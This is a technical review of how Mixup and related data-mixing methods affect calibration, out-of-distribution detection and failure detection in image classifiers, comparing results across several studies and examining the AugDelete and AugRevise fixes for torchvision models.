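| ImageNet-C | 12.0 | 7.3 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| ImageNet-C-bar | 20.7 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 15.0 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 19.7 | 44.6 | 43.5 | 13.2 | 11.0 |

PixMix had the lowest calibration error on every set without using soft labels, so good calibration under corruption does not require them. It also reduced the share of misclassified images on CIFAR-10-C from 26.4% to 9.5%, while Mixup reduced it to 21.0%. PixMix's developers ran the comparison, and they had more reason to tune PixMix than its competitors.

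Mixup had a lower calibration error than AugMix on CIFAR-100-C (13.0 points against 18.8), although AugMix misclassified far fewer images (35.4% against 48.0%). A less confident model can therefore be better calibrated than a much more accurate one. A user who needs correct answers on damaged images would still choose AugMix.

On ImageNet, Mixup improved calibration on both corrupted sets and did not change it much on clean images. Part of the improvement came from accuracy, which rose by 6 points on ImageNet-C-bar.

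Wen and colleagues also combined AugMix with Mixup by blending two images that AugMix had altered. The table gives accuracy and ECE on the corrupted CIFAR sets.

| Training | BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-10-C | BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-100-C | Deep ensemble, CIFAR-10-C | Deep ensemble, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 89.5%, 2.6 | 67.1%, 7.1 | 89.5%, 3.3 | 68.2%, 6.7 |
| AugMix with Mixup | 90.1%, 2.8 | 69.3%, 4.8 | 90.0%, 4.3 | 69.3%, 7.6 |
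| AugMix with CAMixup | 89.8%, 2.4 | 68.7%, 4.4 | 89.9%, 4.7 | 69.2%, 5.9 |

Adding Mixup to AugMix raised accuracy in all four cases but improved calibration only for BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-100-C. This fits the offset explanation. AugMix alone already left little calibration error on CIFAR-10-C, and averaging lowers the confidence of deep ensembles further, so adding Mixup can easily make predictions underconfident. Mixup doesn't always improve accuracy either. In the AugMix paper, a single wide ResNet misclassified 11.2% of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images with AugMix alone and 13.3% with AugMix and Mixup together.

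### Conflicting results on ImageNet-R

The PixMix and RegMixup papers report opposite effects of Mixup on calibration for ImageNet-R, a dataset of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. In the PixMix experiments, Mixup raised the RMS calibration error from 19.7 to 44.6 points. In the RegMixup experiments, it lowered AdaECE from 20.48 to 14.70 points before temperature scaling. Both groups used a ResNet-50, and Mixup slightly improved accuracy in both cases.

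The measures' different weighting of errors cannot explain opposite effects of this size, but training may explain some of the difference. The PixMix experiments trained a pretrained ResNet-50 for another 90 epochs, whereas Pinto and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with the weak setting α = 0.1.

An error of 44.6 points is also hard to reconcile with the same Mixup network's other results, including its 37.7% accuracy on the renditions. If the error came mostly from overconfidence, the network would have to be about as confident on cartoons and origami as on ordinary photographs. If it came mostly from underconfidence, the network's confidence on most renditions would have to be close to zero.

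One possible cause is the scoring. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and a network's confidence depends on whether the softmax includes the other 800. Including them might affect Mixup and CutMix more than the other methods, because these two train networks to divide probability between classes and are the only methods with errors above 40 points. Rescoring the same networks both ways would test this. Until someone does, the PixMix figure is weak evidence that Mixup harms calibration on renditions, and the smaller gain in the other paper also needs confirmation.

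## Detecting unfamiliar inputs: classifiers trained with and without mixing

AUROC depends only on how images rank, so lowering every confidence equally doesn't affect it, and Mixup can affect the detection of unknown classes only by changing the ranking. Reported effects on AUROC range from a gain of 23 points to a drop of 88, both in tests on random noise. The effects are smaller on photographs of unknown classes, and most are drops when the score is confidence or entropy. Adding an ordinary training loss on unmixed images seems to turn the drop into a gain.

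### The favourable result of 2019

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained VGG-16 on the ten classes of STL-10, then tested it on photographs from ImageNet classes it had not seen and on Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training images. The table gives AUROC in percent. The dropout row averages ten passes with random units switched off.

| Method | Unseen ImageNet classes | Gaussian noise |
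|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.57 | 73.28 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 | 83.28 | 95.93 |
| Dropout at test time | 78.93 | 70.57 |
| Standard, temperature scaling | 56.2 | 54.2 |

Mixup ranked first on both outlier sets, but its lead on real photographs was under 3 points. Thulasidasan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one network and two outlier sets.

The AUROC figures for temperature scaling are surprisingly low. Thulasidasan and colleagues explain that scaling reduces confidence on both known and unknown images, but this can lower the AUROC only if it changes how the images rank by confidence. Temperature scaling never changes that ranking with two classes, but it can with ten. Suppose one image has a second class 3 logits below the top class and the rest far lower, while another image has all nine other classes 5.5 logits below the top. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers confidence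 from 95% to 82% on the first image and from 96% to 63% on the second, which reverses their order.

A fall from 81% to 56% would require a great many such reversals. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) found that ODIN, a detector that combines temperature scaling with small changes to the image, rejected more images from unrelated datasets than plain confidence did. The 2019 figures may therefore reflect a fault in the fitting or scoring, and they are weak evidence that Mixup detects unknown classes better than a recalibrated standard network.

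Another experiment in the same paper helps explain the noise result. Thulasidasan and colleagues added random perturbations of increasing size to STL-10 images. The standard network's confidence fell at first, then rose again as the images moved further from the training data. The Mixup network's confidence fell gradually, roughly in step with its accuracy.

### The opposite result with CutMix

Yun and colleagues found that Mixup made detection much worse. They trained PyramidNet-200, a large convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 and ranked images by maximum softmax probability. They also tested CutMix and Cutout. Cutout blanks out a square of each training image and keeps the hard label. LSUN and iSUN are collections of scene photographs. The table gives AUROC in percent.

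| Unknown images | Standard | Mixup | Cutout | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, cropped | 88.9 | 71.6 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, resized | 84.2 | 56.8 | 82.8 | 91.9 |
| LSUN, cropped | 86.5 | 76.3 | 85.7 | 90.3 |
| LSUN, resized | 86.4 | 59.0 | 84.0 | 93.7 |
| iSUN | 85.1 | 57.0 | 82.8 | 93.0 |
| Uniform noise | 89.2 | 0.8 | 35.6 | 99.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 90.7 | 23.4 | 24.3 | 99.7 |
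| Average | 87.3 | 49.3 | 68.7 | 94.4 |

An AUROC below 50% means that the network tends to be more confident about unknown images than about known ones. The Mixup network's AUROC on noise images was 0.8%, so it was almost always more confident about a noise image than about a photograph of a known class.

The noise results are less informative than their size suggests. Images of random noise probably look much alike to a network and get nearly the same confidence, so the AUROC depends on what share of known images have higher confidence than that. Consistent with this, the standard network had an AUROC of 89.2% on uniform noise but rejected none of it at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images. Both would happen if every noise image had the same confidence and about 89% of known images exceeded it. A modest change in that confidence can move the AUROC from one end of its range to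 the other, which may be why Gaussian noise produced Mixup's best result in one study and one of its worst in the other.

Without the two noise sets, the averages are 86.2% for standard training, 64.1% for Mixup, 84.2% for Cutout and 92.3% for CutMix. Mixup is still 22 percentage points below standard training.

Mixup and CutMix both use soft labels, so soft labels cannot explain the difference between them. Networks trained with Cutout, which keeps hard labels, also collapsed on noise, so soft labels are not needed for a collapse. Yun and colleagues attribute the collapse to overconfidence on unknown images. They also found that Mixup networks relied on small regions of an image when locating objects. If a small feature is enough to make a network confident, a chance match in an unfamiliar image may be more likely to do so, though this is a guess.

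A later study from the same group suggests that the difference depends heavily on the rest of the training setup. In *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, Chun, Oh and colleagues (2020) combined each method with label smoothing and with ShakeDrop, which adds noise to the network's internal features. The table gives the average percentage detection error over the same seven outlier sets, using the best threshold for each network; guessing would give an error of 50%.

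| Training | Alone | With label smoothing | With ShakeDrop | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.05 | 17.59 | 19.76 | 25.59 |
| Cutout | 28.73 | 17.92 | 19.55 | 18.40 |
| Mixup | 39.09 | 28.56 | 22.92 | 18.54 |
| CutMix | 10.95 | 13.56 | 19.82 | 18.89 |

The gap between Mixup and CutMix is 28 points when each is used alone and disappears when both additions are present. The two noise sets may account for some of these differences. If a change in the training recipe took a network from perfect detection of both sets to guessing, the average error would rise by 14 points.

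The first column matches the CutMix paper's results, so it is probably not an independent repeat. The CutMix paper does not give the α used in its detection test, but it was almost certainly 1, because the Mixup network of Chun and colleagues has the same classification error, 15.63%, as the earlier network trained at α = 1.

Chun and colleagues also tested Mixup and label smoothing together in one network, a comparison that was missing for ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the ECE was 8.00 points with neither method, 2.51 with label smoothing, 7.89 with Mixup and 15.20 with both. Since label smoothing lowers confidence, the increase from 7.89 to 15.20 suggests that the Mixup network was already underconfident on known images. It could still be highly confident on noise.

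### High entropy and RegMixup

Pinto and colleagues rank images by the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. A good detector gives known images low entropy and unknown images high entropy.

Pinto and colleagues tested how Mixup affects entropy by blending 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes at 20 evenly spaced values of λ. A standard 28-layer wide ResNet had low entropy almost everywhere, even on heavily mixed images. A network trained with Mixup had higher entropy for almost every λ, including values close to 0 and 1, where the image is nearly unmixed. They conclude that high entropy on both known and unknown images makes the two hard to separate.

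Higher entropy is only part of the explanation, because raising every image's entropy equally would leave the ranking unchanged. Mixup must also bring the entropies of known and unfamiliar images closer together, for example by raising entropy more on known images, where it started near zero.

They attribute the problem to a Mixup network never training on an unmixed image. That is literally true, but at α = 0.3, the small value they used on the CIFAR sets, about 28% of blends are at least 99% one image, with labels mixed in the same proportion. The network therefore trains on nearly clean images as well as a continuous range of slightly and heavily mixed ones.

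RegMixup adds the ordinary loss on a clean image to the loss on a blend:

$$\text{loss} = \text{CE}\bigl(f(x_A),\, y_A\bigr) + \eta\,\text{CE}\bigl(f(\tilde{x}),\, \tilde{y}\bigr)$$

CE is the usual classification loss, f(x) is the network's prediction, and η = 1 works well. The clean images maintain accuracy, so the blends can be much stronger. Cross-validation gave α = 10 or 20, which usually puts λ between 0.4 and 0.6 and gives the leading class just under 60% of the label on average.

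The network therefore learns from two clearly different kinds of image: clean ones with one-hot labels, and blends that resemble no real object and have labels split almost evenly. Pinto and colleagues regard the blends as stand-ins for unknown inputs. In their test on blends of two clean images, the RegMixup network's entropy was low near the clean images and high everywhere between them.

The table compares AUROC in percent, averaged over five runs. Each cell gives the wide ResNet first and ResNet-50 second.

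| Known → unknown | Standard | Mixup | RegMixup | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 88.6, 88.6 | 83.2, 84.2 | 89.6, 89.6 | 91.3, 91.4 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 96.0, 93.2 | 87.5, 89.4 | 96.7, 95.4 | 97.5, 96.9 |
| CIFAR-10 → Tiny-ImageNet | 86.4, 87.8 | 84.0, 84.9 | 90.2, 90.0 | 89.5, 90.5 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 81.1, 79.3 | 78.4, 77.0 | 81.3, 79.4 | 83.3, 81.9 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 79.7, 82.5 | 78.7, 76.9 | 89.3, 88.7 | 85.1, 85.1 |
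| CIFAR-100 → Tiny-ImageNet | 81.0, 79.9 | 80.6, 80.1 | 83.1, 82.6 | 83.4, 82.2 |

Mixup was worse than standard training in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by up to 8.5 points. RegMixup was better than standard training in all 12, but by only 0.1 to 0.2 points when CIFAR-10 was the unknown set. The ensemble beat RegMixup in eight of the 12, at about five times the computing cost. (In the first row, the standard and RegMixup scores are identical for both networks to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.)

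RegMixup also scored highest on ImageNet-O, a difficult set of photographs from unknown classes, with 57.1% against 56.0% for standard training and 55.5% for Mixup, though none of these scores is far above chance.

### Tempered mixup

Even a perfectly mixed image in RegMixup has a label that gives 50% to each of two classes. Roady, Hayes and Kanan (2020), in *Improved Robustness to Open Set Inputs via Tempered Mixup*, argue that such an image should get equal probabilities for all classes, as an unknown object would. They change the Mixup label ỹ to

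$$\tilde{y}_{\text{tempered}} = |2\lambda - 1|\,\tilde{y} + \frac{1 - |2\lambda - 1|}{K}$$

where K is the number of known classes. At λ = 1 the label is still one-hot, and at λ = 0.5 every class gets the same share. At λ = 0.7 with ten classes, a dog-and-cat blend gets 0.34 for "dog", 0.18 for "cat" and 0.06 for each other class, where Mixup would give 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

The full loss weights the uniform part by ζ, and ζ = 1 gives the label above. Roady and colleagues found that raising ζ improved results until it began to reduce accuracy. They equate ζ = 0 with ordinary Mixup, but that setting still gives less weight to evenly mixed images.

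The main measure is the area under the open-set classification curve (AUOSC). The curve plots the share of known images that the network accepts and classifies correctly against the share of unknown images it accepts, as the confidence threshold varies. Unlike AUROC, AUOSC rises with accuracy on the known classes. The table gives AUOSC in percent for a 32-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training | SVHN | LSUN | Tiny-ImageNet |
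|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.7 | 79.3 | 76.9 |
| Mixup | 81.9 | 79.7 | 78.9 |
| Tempered mixup | 83.4 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| CutMix | 62.5 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| Tempered CutMix | 72.7 | 78.0 | 75.7 |

Tempering improved Mixup on all three sets, by 0.9 to 2.1 points. It improved CutMix only on SVHN.

Mixup and CutMix rank in the opposite order to the one Yun and colleagues found. Here Mixup stays close to standard training, while CutMix falls 20 points behind on SVHN. Lower accuracy cannot explain that gap, because CutMix matches standard training on the other two sets and the known images are the same for all three. Both studies rank images by maximum softmax probability, yet their results differ, so neither Mixup nor CutMix has a fixed effect on detection.

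Label smoothing did badly in the same experiments. With the threshold set to accept 10% of Tiny-ImageNet images, the standard network accepted and correctly classified 52% of known images, and the label-smoothing network only 9%. But label smoothing helped on handwritten digits, with letters as the unknown images.

Roady and colleagues also trained an 18-layer ResNet on 500 ImageNet classes and tested it on photographs from 339 other categories. Tempered mixup did about as well as Objectosphere, which trains on extra background images. Combining the two worked best.

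### Distances between features

Mixup looks better when the score uses the network's internal features. In *Effects of Common Regularization Techniques on Open-Set Recognition*, Rabin, Davis and colleagues (2024) averaged the feature vectors of each known class, taken just before the network's last layer. They scored each image by its distance to the nearest average, with a larger distance suggesting an unknown class. They drew λ uniformly (α = 1). The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over three runs.

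| Known → unknown | Standard, no weight decay | Weight decay | Label smoothing | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 CIFAR-10 classes → other 4 | 68 | 74 | 73 | 78 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 65 | 88 | 80 | 83 | 89 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 55 | 73 | 74 | 69 | 73 |
| 100 Tiny-ImageNet classes → other 100 | 53 | 69 | 68 | 63 | 69 |
| 35 aircraft families → other 35 | 65 | 66 | 57 | 68 | 61 |

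Mixup improved AUROC on all five splits, but the baseline was unusually weak because it had no weight decay. Adding weight decay alone beat Mixup on three of the five. Most training recipes include weight decay, so Mixup is useful in practice only if it still helps alongside it. The tests that combined weight decay with augmentation used CutMix instead of Mixup, and each was run only once. On CIFAR-10, CutMix with weight decay scored 89%, the same as CutMix alone and 2 points more than weight decay alone in the same test.

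Rabin and colleagues suggest that regularisation moves the known classes apart, leaving room between them for unknown images. The Mixup results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation, as the average cosine similarity between class averages fell from 0.58 to 0.42. But it stayed at 0.63 on CIFAR-100 and rose from 0.73 to 0.77 on Tiny-ImageNet, even though AUROC improved by 14 and 10 points respectively. Changes in the length of the feature vectors may explain these improvements, since length affects the distance score but not cosine similarity.

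### Mixing with real outliers

The methods so far mix known images with one another. Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE), the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, mixes known images with real photographs of other things. (This is a third research group whose lead author is called Zhang.) The label changes from the known class to equal probabilities for all K known classes:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_{\text{known}} + (1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{outlier}}, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda\, y_{\text{known}} + \frac{1-\lambda}{K}$$

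The last term applies to every class. The training loss also includes ordinary clean images. MixOE extends outlier exposure, which trains a network to assign equal probability to every class when given an unmixed outlier image.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to detect unknown classes that closely resemble known ones, such as a new bird species shown to a bird classifier. They trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of four datasets: aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. For each network, they held out some classes as similar unknowns and used the other three datasets as dissimilar unknowns. For outliers, they used web photographs after removing those related to any of the four subjects.

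The measure is the share of unknown images that a network rejects when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. The table gives the change in this share from standard training, in percentage points, first for unknown classes similar to the known ones and then for the other datasets.

| Known images | Outlier exposure | MixOE |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | −1.3, +27.6 | +6.1, +20.0 |
| Cars | −3.6, +12.5 | +6.9, +12.2 |
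| Butterflies | −1.8, +4.9 | +5.7, +6.4 |
| Birds | −1.0, +29.3 | +4.3, +17.6 |

Outlier exposure helped detect only images unlike the known classes, while MixOE also helped detect similar ones. The outliers lie far from the known classes, and blending them with images from those classes produces examples in between, where a new bird species is likely to fall. A version that pastes patches, as CutMix does, worked at least as well on the similar classes. MixOE also raised accuracy on the known classes by about 1 point.

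Zhang and colleagues isolated the role of the outliers by keeping the clean-image loss but mixing only known images with one another, which is essentially RegMixup. This also improved the detection of similar unknown classes, though less than MixOE did, and it rarely helped with dissimilar ones. They point out that a mixture of two one-hot labels always gives some class a target probability of at least 50%. With 200 known classes, MixOE can lower the highest target probability to 0.5%.

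Simply adding outlier exposure to ordinary mixing lowered accuracy by up to 10%, probably because the network can represent outliers and blends of known images similarly even though their labels conflict.

### Which design choices matter

The table lists the four studies that report AUROC for both standard training and Mixup, with noise sets kept separate. The AUROC figures are percentages, averaged over each study's outlier sets and networks.

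| Study | Score | α | Unknown images | Standard | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thulasidasan and colleagues | Confidence | 0.4 | Photographs | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| Thulasidasan and colleagues | Confidence | 0.4 | Noise | 73.3 | 95.9 |
| Yun and colleagues | Confidence | Probably 1 | Photographs | 86.2 | 64.1 |
| Yun and colleagues | Confidence | Probably 1 | Noise | 90.0 | 12.1 |
| Pinto and colleagues, CIFAR | Entropy | 0.3 | Photographs | 85.3 | 82.1 |
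| Rabin and colleagues | Feature distance | 1 | Photographs | 61.2 | 72.2 |

Using noise as the outlier set produced both the largest gain and the largest loss, and neither result predicts how a network will respond to photographs of unknown classes.

The choice of detection score probably explains why α = 1 looks harmful in one study and helpful in another. Confidence and entropy depend directly on the probabilities that the soft labels alter, while feature distance does not use the last layer. But Rabin and colleagues also removed weight decay and did not compare confidence scores on the same networks. None of the four studies tested Mixup with the maximum logit, which soft-label training could also disturb by shrinking the features.

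Among the studies that use confidence or entropy, detection worsens most at the largest α. This may be because stronger mixing lowers confidence more on known images, but the studies also use different networks and datasets. A large α is not harmful in itself, since RegMixup uses 10 or 20 and improves detection.

The most likely reason for that is the use of clean images in training. RegMixup and the mixing-only version of MixOE both include them, and both improved detection. But RegMixup also changes α, so comparing it with ordinary Mixup does not isolate the effect of the clean images. Results from Thulasidasan et al. and Roady et al. also show that leaving out clean images does not always worsen detection. Training the same network at several values of α, with and without the clean loss, and scoring each version in several ways would separate these effects.

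### Detecting mistakes on known classes

A classifier also needs to detect its own errors on images of known classes. Failure detection measures how well a score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. Selective classification uses that ranking to keep only predictions whose confidence passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of images whose predictions are kept, and risk is the error rate among those predictions.

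Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and we discard its 200 least confident predictions. If all 100 mistakes are among those 200, the risk falls from 10% to zero. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the risk stays at about 10%.

Better calibration does not guarantee a better ranking of inputs by confidence. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that popular calibration methods often made failure detection worse, including on ImageNet, and that temperature scaling made almost no difference. The second finding is expected, because a single temperature mostly preserves the order of the confidences.

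Scores designed to detect unknown classes, including ODIN, energy and the maximum logit, also harmed failure detection. If a classifier mislabels a photo of a dog, a class it was trained on, an OOD detector should accept the photo but a failure detector should flag it.

A short search found no figures on how Mixup itself affects failure detection, so any claim that Mixup harms failure detection rests on indirect evidence. Soft labels may erase differences between easy and hard images, which would make mistakes harder to detect. But Mixup also often raises accuracy, which leaves fewer mistakes to detect.

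The eight-exit network of Severino de Araujo and colleagues shows why the comparison needs equal coverage. Mixup improved accuracy at the first exit, but coverage there fell from 58% to 41%. Raising the standard network's threshold would also reduce its coverage to 41%, by dropping 17 of every 100 images. If about 30% of the dropped answers were wrong, the rest would be as accurate as Mixup's. The published figures do not show whether Mixup improved the ranking or only made the same threshold stricter.

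*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) assesses the two tasks jointly. This is closer to how people use confidence thresholds in practice, where the same threshold is used to flag both misclassified images of known classes and images outside those classes.

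## Released ImageNet models whose training recipes include Mixup

Many people download an image classifier instead of training one, and the training recipes for popular downloads often include Mixup. Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, offers two versions of several ImageNet networks. The second versions are more accurate, but Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found them much worse at detecting unknown classes. They traced most of this decline in detection to soft labels, although Mixup contributed less than their summary suggests.

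### Two versions of the same network

The table gives accuracy and AUROC in percent, with the first version's value before the second's. AUROC is the average over a harder and an easier group of unknown images, with the maximum logit as the score.

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 → 80.9 | 83.0 → 72.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6 → 81.2 | 83.9 → 75.7 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5 → 81.6 | 83.9 → 67.4 |
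| RegNet | 80.4 → 83.0 | 83.4 → 75.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 80.3 → 77.3 |

Xiong and colleagues describe the fall for ResNet-50 as 12%, a relative figure equal to about 10 percentage points. They also say that the pattern extends to transformers, but they list only second versions of those models, so the comparison covers only convolutional networks.

The drop depends heavily on the score. For ResNet-50, nearest-neighbour distance lost only 0.7 points, and GEN, an entropy-like score computed from the softmax probabilities, lost 0.8. The energy score fell from 82.7% to 52.9%, barely better than guessing. One possible reason is that an unknown image with many middling logits can have as high an energy score as a known image with one large logit.

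These downloads alone cannot show what caused the fall, because the second recipe differs from the first in at least eight ways. It adds label smoothing, Mixup, CutMix, random erasing (which blanks out part of an image) and TrivialAugment (which applies one randomly chosen alteration, such as a change of brightness). It also removes weight decay from the normalisation layers, averages the network's weights during training, and runs for 600 epochs instead of about 100. Finding the same fall in five architectures doesn't help much, since all five received roughly the same changes.

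### Changing one part of the recipe at a time

Xiong and colleagues therefore trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and added one change at a time to the first recipe. They trained each version with three random seeds. The table gives percentages, with AUROC averaged over the two groups of unknown images.

| Change to the first recipe | Accuracy | AUROC, maximum logit | AUROC, nearest neighbour |
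|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| Label smoothing, share 0.1 | 86.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Mixup, α = 0.2 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 86.1 |
| CutMix, α = 1 | 86.3 | 82.5 | 85.2 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 86.9 | 85.1 | 85.6 |
| Random erasing | 86.5 | 86.8 | 85.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 87.0 | 86.8 | 85.7 |
| Changed weight decay | 86.4 | 87.2 | 85.7 |
| Weight averaging | 86.4 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Twice as many epochs | 87.0 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
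| Label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix | 86.9 | 83.3 | 85.7 |
| Full second recipe | 88.1 | 82.0 | 86.6 |

Label smoothing and CutMix clearly lower detection by maximum logit. The changes that do not alter the labels affect it by less than a point. Nearest-neighbour scores change little throughout, and the largest drop is 1.4 points, for CutMix.

The main text of *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* attributes the second versions' poor detection to label smoothing and "mixup", but the supplement explains that "mixup" there means Mixup and CutMix together. Tested separately, Mixup at torchvision's α of 0.2 lowers detection performance by 0.5 points, and CutMix lowers it by 4.6. I would therefore not attribute the poor detection mainly to Mixup, since CutMix and label smoothing did far more damage in this experiment.

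Mixup does become harmful at larger α. The table gives AUROC by maximum logit and then accuracy, both in percent, for each method alone.

| α | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.48, 87.11 | 83.93, 86.68 |
| 1 | 84.70, 86.27 | 82.45, 86.30 |
| 10 | 81.82, 82.04 | 81.58, 85.89 |

This sweep isolates the effect of α, unlike the detection studies in the previous section. At α = 1, Mixup is as accurate as standard training but 2.3 points worse at detection, so lower accuracy can't explain the drop. At α = 10, accuracy is more than 4 points lower, which may explain part of the further drop in detection.

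Label smoothing shows no such steady trend. AUROC was 84.0% with a share of 0.1, 84.7% with 0.5 and 81.3% with 0.95, although the supplement says larger shares cause larger losses.

The mixing methods show a similar pattern on the CIFAR sets. Mixup and CutMix together lowered maximum-logit AUROC from 89.3% to 86.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.4% to 75.1% on CIFAR-100. With nearest-neighbour distance, they raised AUROC by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 0.3 points on CIFAR-100. TrivialAugment did have an effect on CIFAR-10, where it raised maximum-logit AUROC by more than 4 points.

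### How smaller logits change the ranking

Detection gets worse when the maximum logit falls by a larger fraction for known images than for unknown ones. Cutting it by the same fraction for every image would leave AUROC unchanged.

Suppose a known image has a maximum logit of 7 and an unknown one has 6, so the detector ranks them correctly. If soft labels cut the known image's logit by 40% and the unknown image's by 20%, the logits become 4.2 and 4.8, and the ranking is wrong. With these cuts, the order flips only when the unknown image's original logit was between 75% and 100% of the known image's.

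Xiong and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let r_k and r_u be the fractions by which the maximum logits of known and unknown images shrink. If r_k is larger than r_u, the chance that a known image outscores an unknown one cannot rise, and the loss grows with

$$\frac{r_k - r_u}{1 - r_u}$$

In the example, this is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The proof assumes that known images have non-negative maximum logits, which held on ImageNet-200. The result is little more than arithmetic, so its importance depends on whether known images lose more. Xiong and colleagues measured this and found that they do, both with label smoothing and with Mixup and CutMix. Random erasing and TrivialAugment hardly changed the maximum logits.

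Another proposition is meant to show why soft labels shrink the maximum logit. Under the usual loss, each training step pushes a class's logit up in proportion to its label share minus its predicted probability. Label smoothing with share s and K classes weakens the push on the true class by s(1 − 1/K), or about 0.1 when s = 0.1.

The argument for Mixup is weaker. The proof replaces the Mixup loss with an approximation, under which the push on the true class c weakens by

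$$\sum_{k \ne c} p_k\Bigl[1 + p_c \log\frac{p_k}{p_c}\Bigr]$$

This sum can be negative, although the proof treats it as nonnegative. With two classes and a probability of 0.9 for the true one, it is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 2.2), or about −0.1, which would mean a stronger push instead of a weaker one. The proposition therefore fails for confident, correct predictions, which are common late in training. The measured shrinkage doesn't depend on the proof, so this error doesn't affect the explanation of the lost AUROC.

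### AugDelete: refitting the last layer

Since nearest-neighbour distance, which ignores the last layer, barely suffered, most of the damage probably lies in that layer, which is cheap to replace. AugDelete does this in three steps:

1. Run the training images through the released network once, without the extra augmentations, and store their features.
2. Train a last layer on those features with one-hot labels, keeping the rest of the network fixed.
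3. Use the new last layer to compute logits and detection scores.

The table gives AUROC in percent for torchvision's ResNet-50. The NNGuide score is energy multiplied by a measure of closeness to the training images.

| Score | First version | Second version | Second version with AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 80.6 | 77.0 | 81.6 |
| Maximum logit | 83.0 | 72.8 | 83.1 |
| Energy | 82.7 | 52.9 | 81.8 |
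| GEN | 83.3 | 82.5 | 83.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.6 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| NNGuide | 86.7 | 65.8 | 77.5 |

AugDelete restores detection by maximum logit while lowering accuracy only from 80.9% to 80.3%, which is still 4 points above the first version. Using a tenth of the training set gave most of the improvement, and using 20% to 30% gave all of it. Retraining the whole network for the same number of epochs was no better overall on ResNet-50 and clearly worse on Swin-T, a transformer.

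Temperature scaling could not have done this, because it preserves the ranking of inputs by maximum logit. Refitting the layer can change how much weight each feature has for each class.

AugDelete repairs less of the damage than the AUROC for maximum logit suggests. When the threshold is set to reject 95% of unknown images, the first version also rejects 53% of known images, the second 85%, and the refitted one 63%. The first version with NNGuide also outperforms the refitted network with any score in the table. On ImageNet-200, AugDelete raised the AUROC of the network trained with Mixup and CutMix only from 85.1% to 85.8%, still below the 87.0% from standard training. Some of the damage is evidently in the features, which AugDelete does not change.

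AugDelete also worked on a ResNet-50 from timm, another widely used model library, raising AUROC by maximum logit from 82.4% to 88.1%. The loss of accuracy varies by model, however. MobileNetV2 lost 2 points and ended up less accurate than its first version.

Xiong and colleagues report no calibration figures. One-hot labels should make the refitted layer more confident, which might correct a downloaded model's underconfidence or make the model overconfident. Anyone who uses AugDelete should fit a new temperature afterwards.

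### AugRevise: retraining with a separation loss

Xiong and colleagues propose AugRevise for people who can retrain a model. It keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment, drops label smoothing, and changes how mixing contributes to the loss.

As a blend of images becomes more even, it gets harder to distinguish from an unknown image by maximum logit and easier to distinguish from a known one. Blends can therefore stand in for unknown images, as in RegMixup, which trains on both clean images and blends. But ordinary mixing narrows the gap between clean images and blends, and Xiong and colleagues found that RegMixup does not reliably keep the two distinguishable.

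AugRevise adds a separation term to RegMixup's loss. Let E be the energy score of the clean image, Ẽ that of the blend, and m the larger of λ and 1 − λ. Then

$$q = \frac{e^{\tilde E}}{e^{E}+e^{\tilde E}}, \qquad t = \frac{m}{1+m}, \qquad \text{loss}_{\text{sep}} = -t\log q - (1-t)\log(1-q)$$

This term is lowest when q = t, that is, when the clean image's energy exceeds the blend's by log(1/m). This target gap is zero for an unmixed image, 0.36 at λ = 0.7 and 0.69 for an even blend. The paper describes the target as a ratio between maximum logits, but the formula sets a difference. After training, AugRevise refits the last layer with AugDelete.

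The table gives results in percent for ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200, with AUROC by maximum logit.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| RegMixup | 87.6 | 87.0 |
| AugRevise, mixing part only | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| AugRevise, complete | 87.7 | 87.9 |
| AugRevise with label smoothing | 87.3 | 87.2 |

(The main paper prints 84.0 for mixing, which is the label-smoothing result. The supplement has the right figure.)

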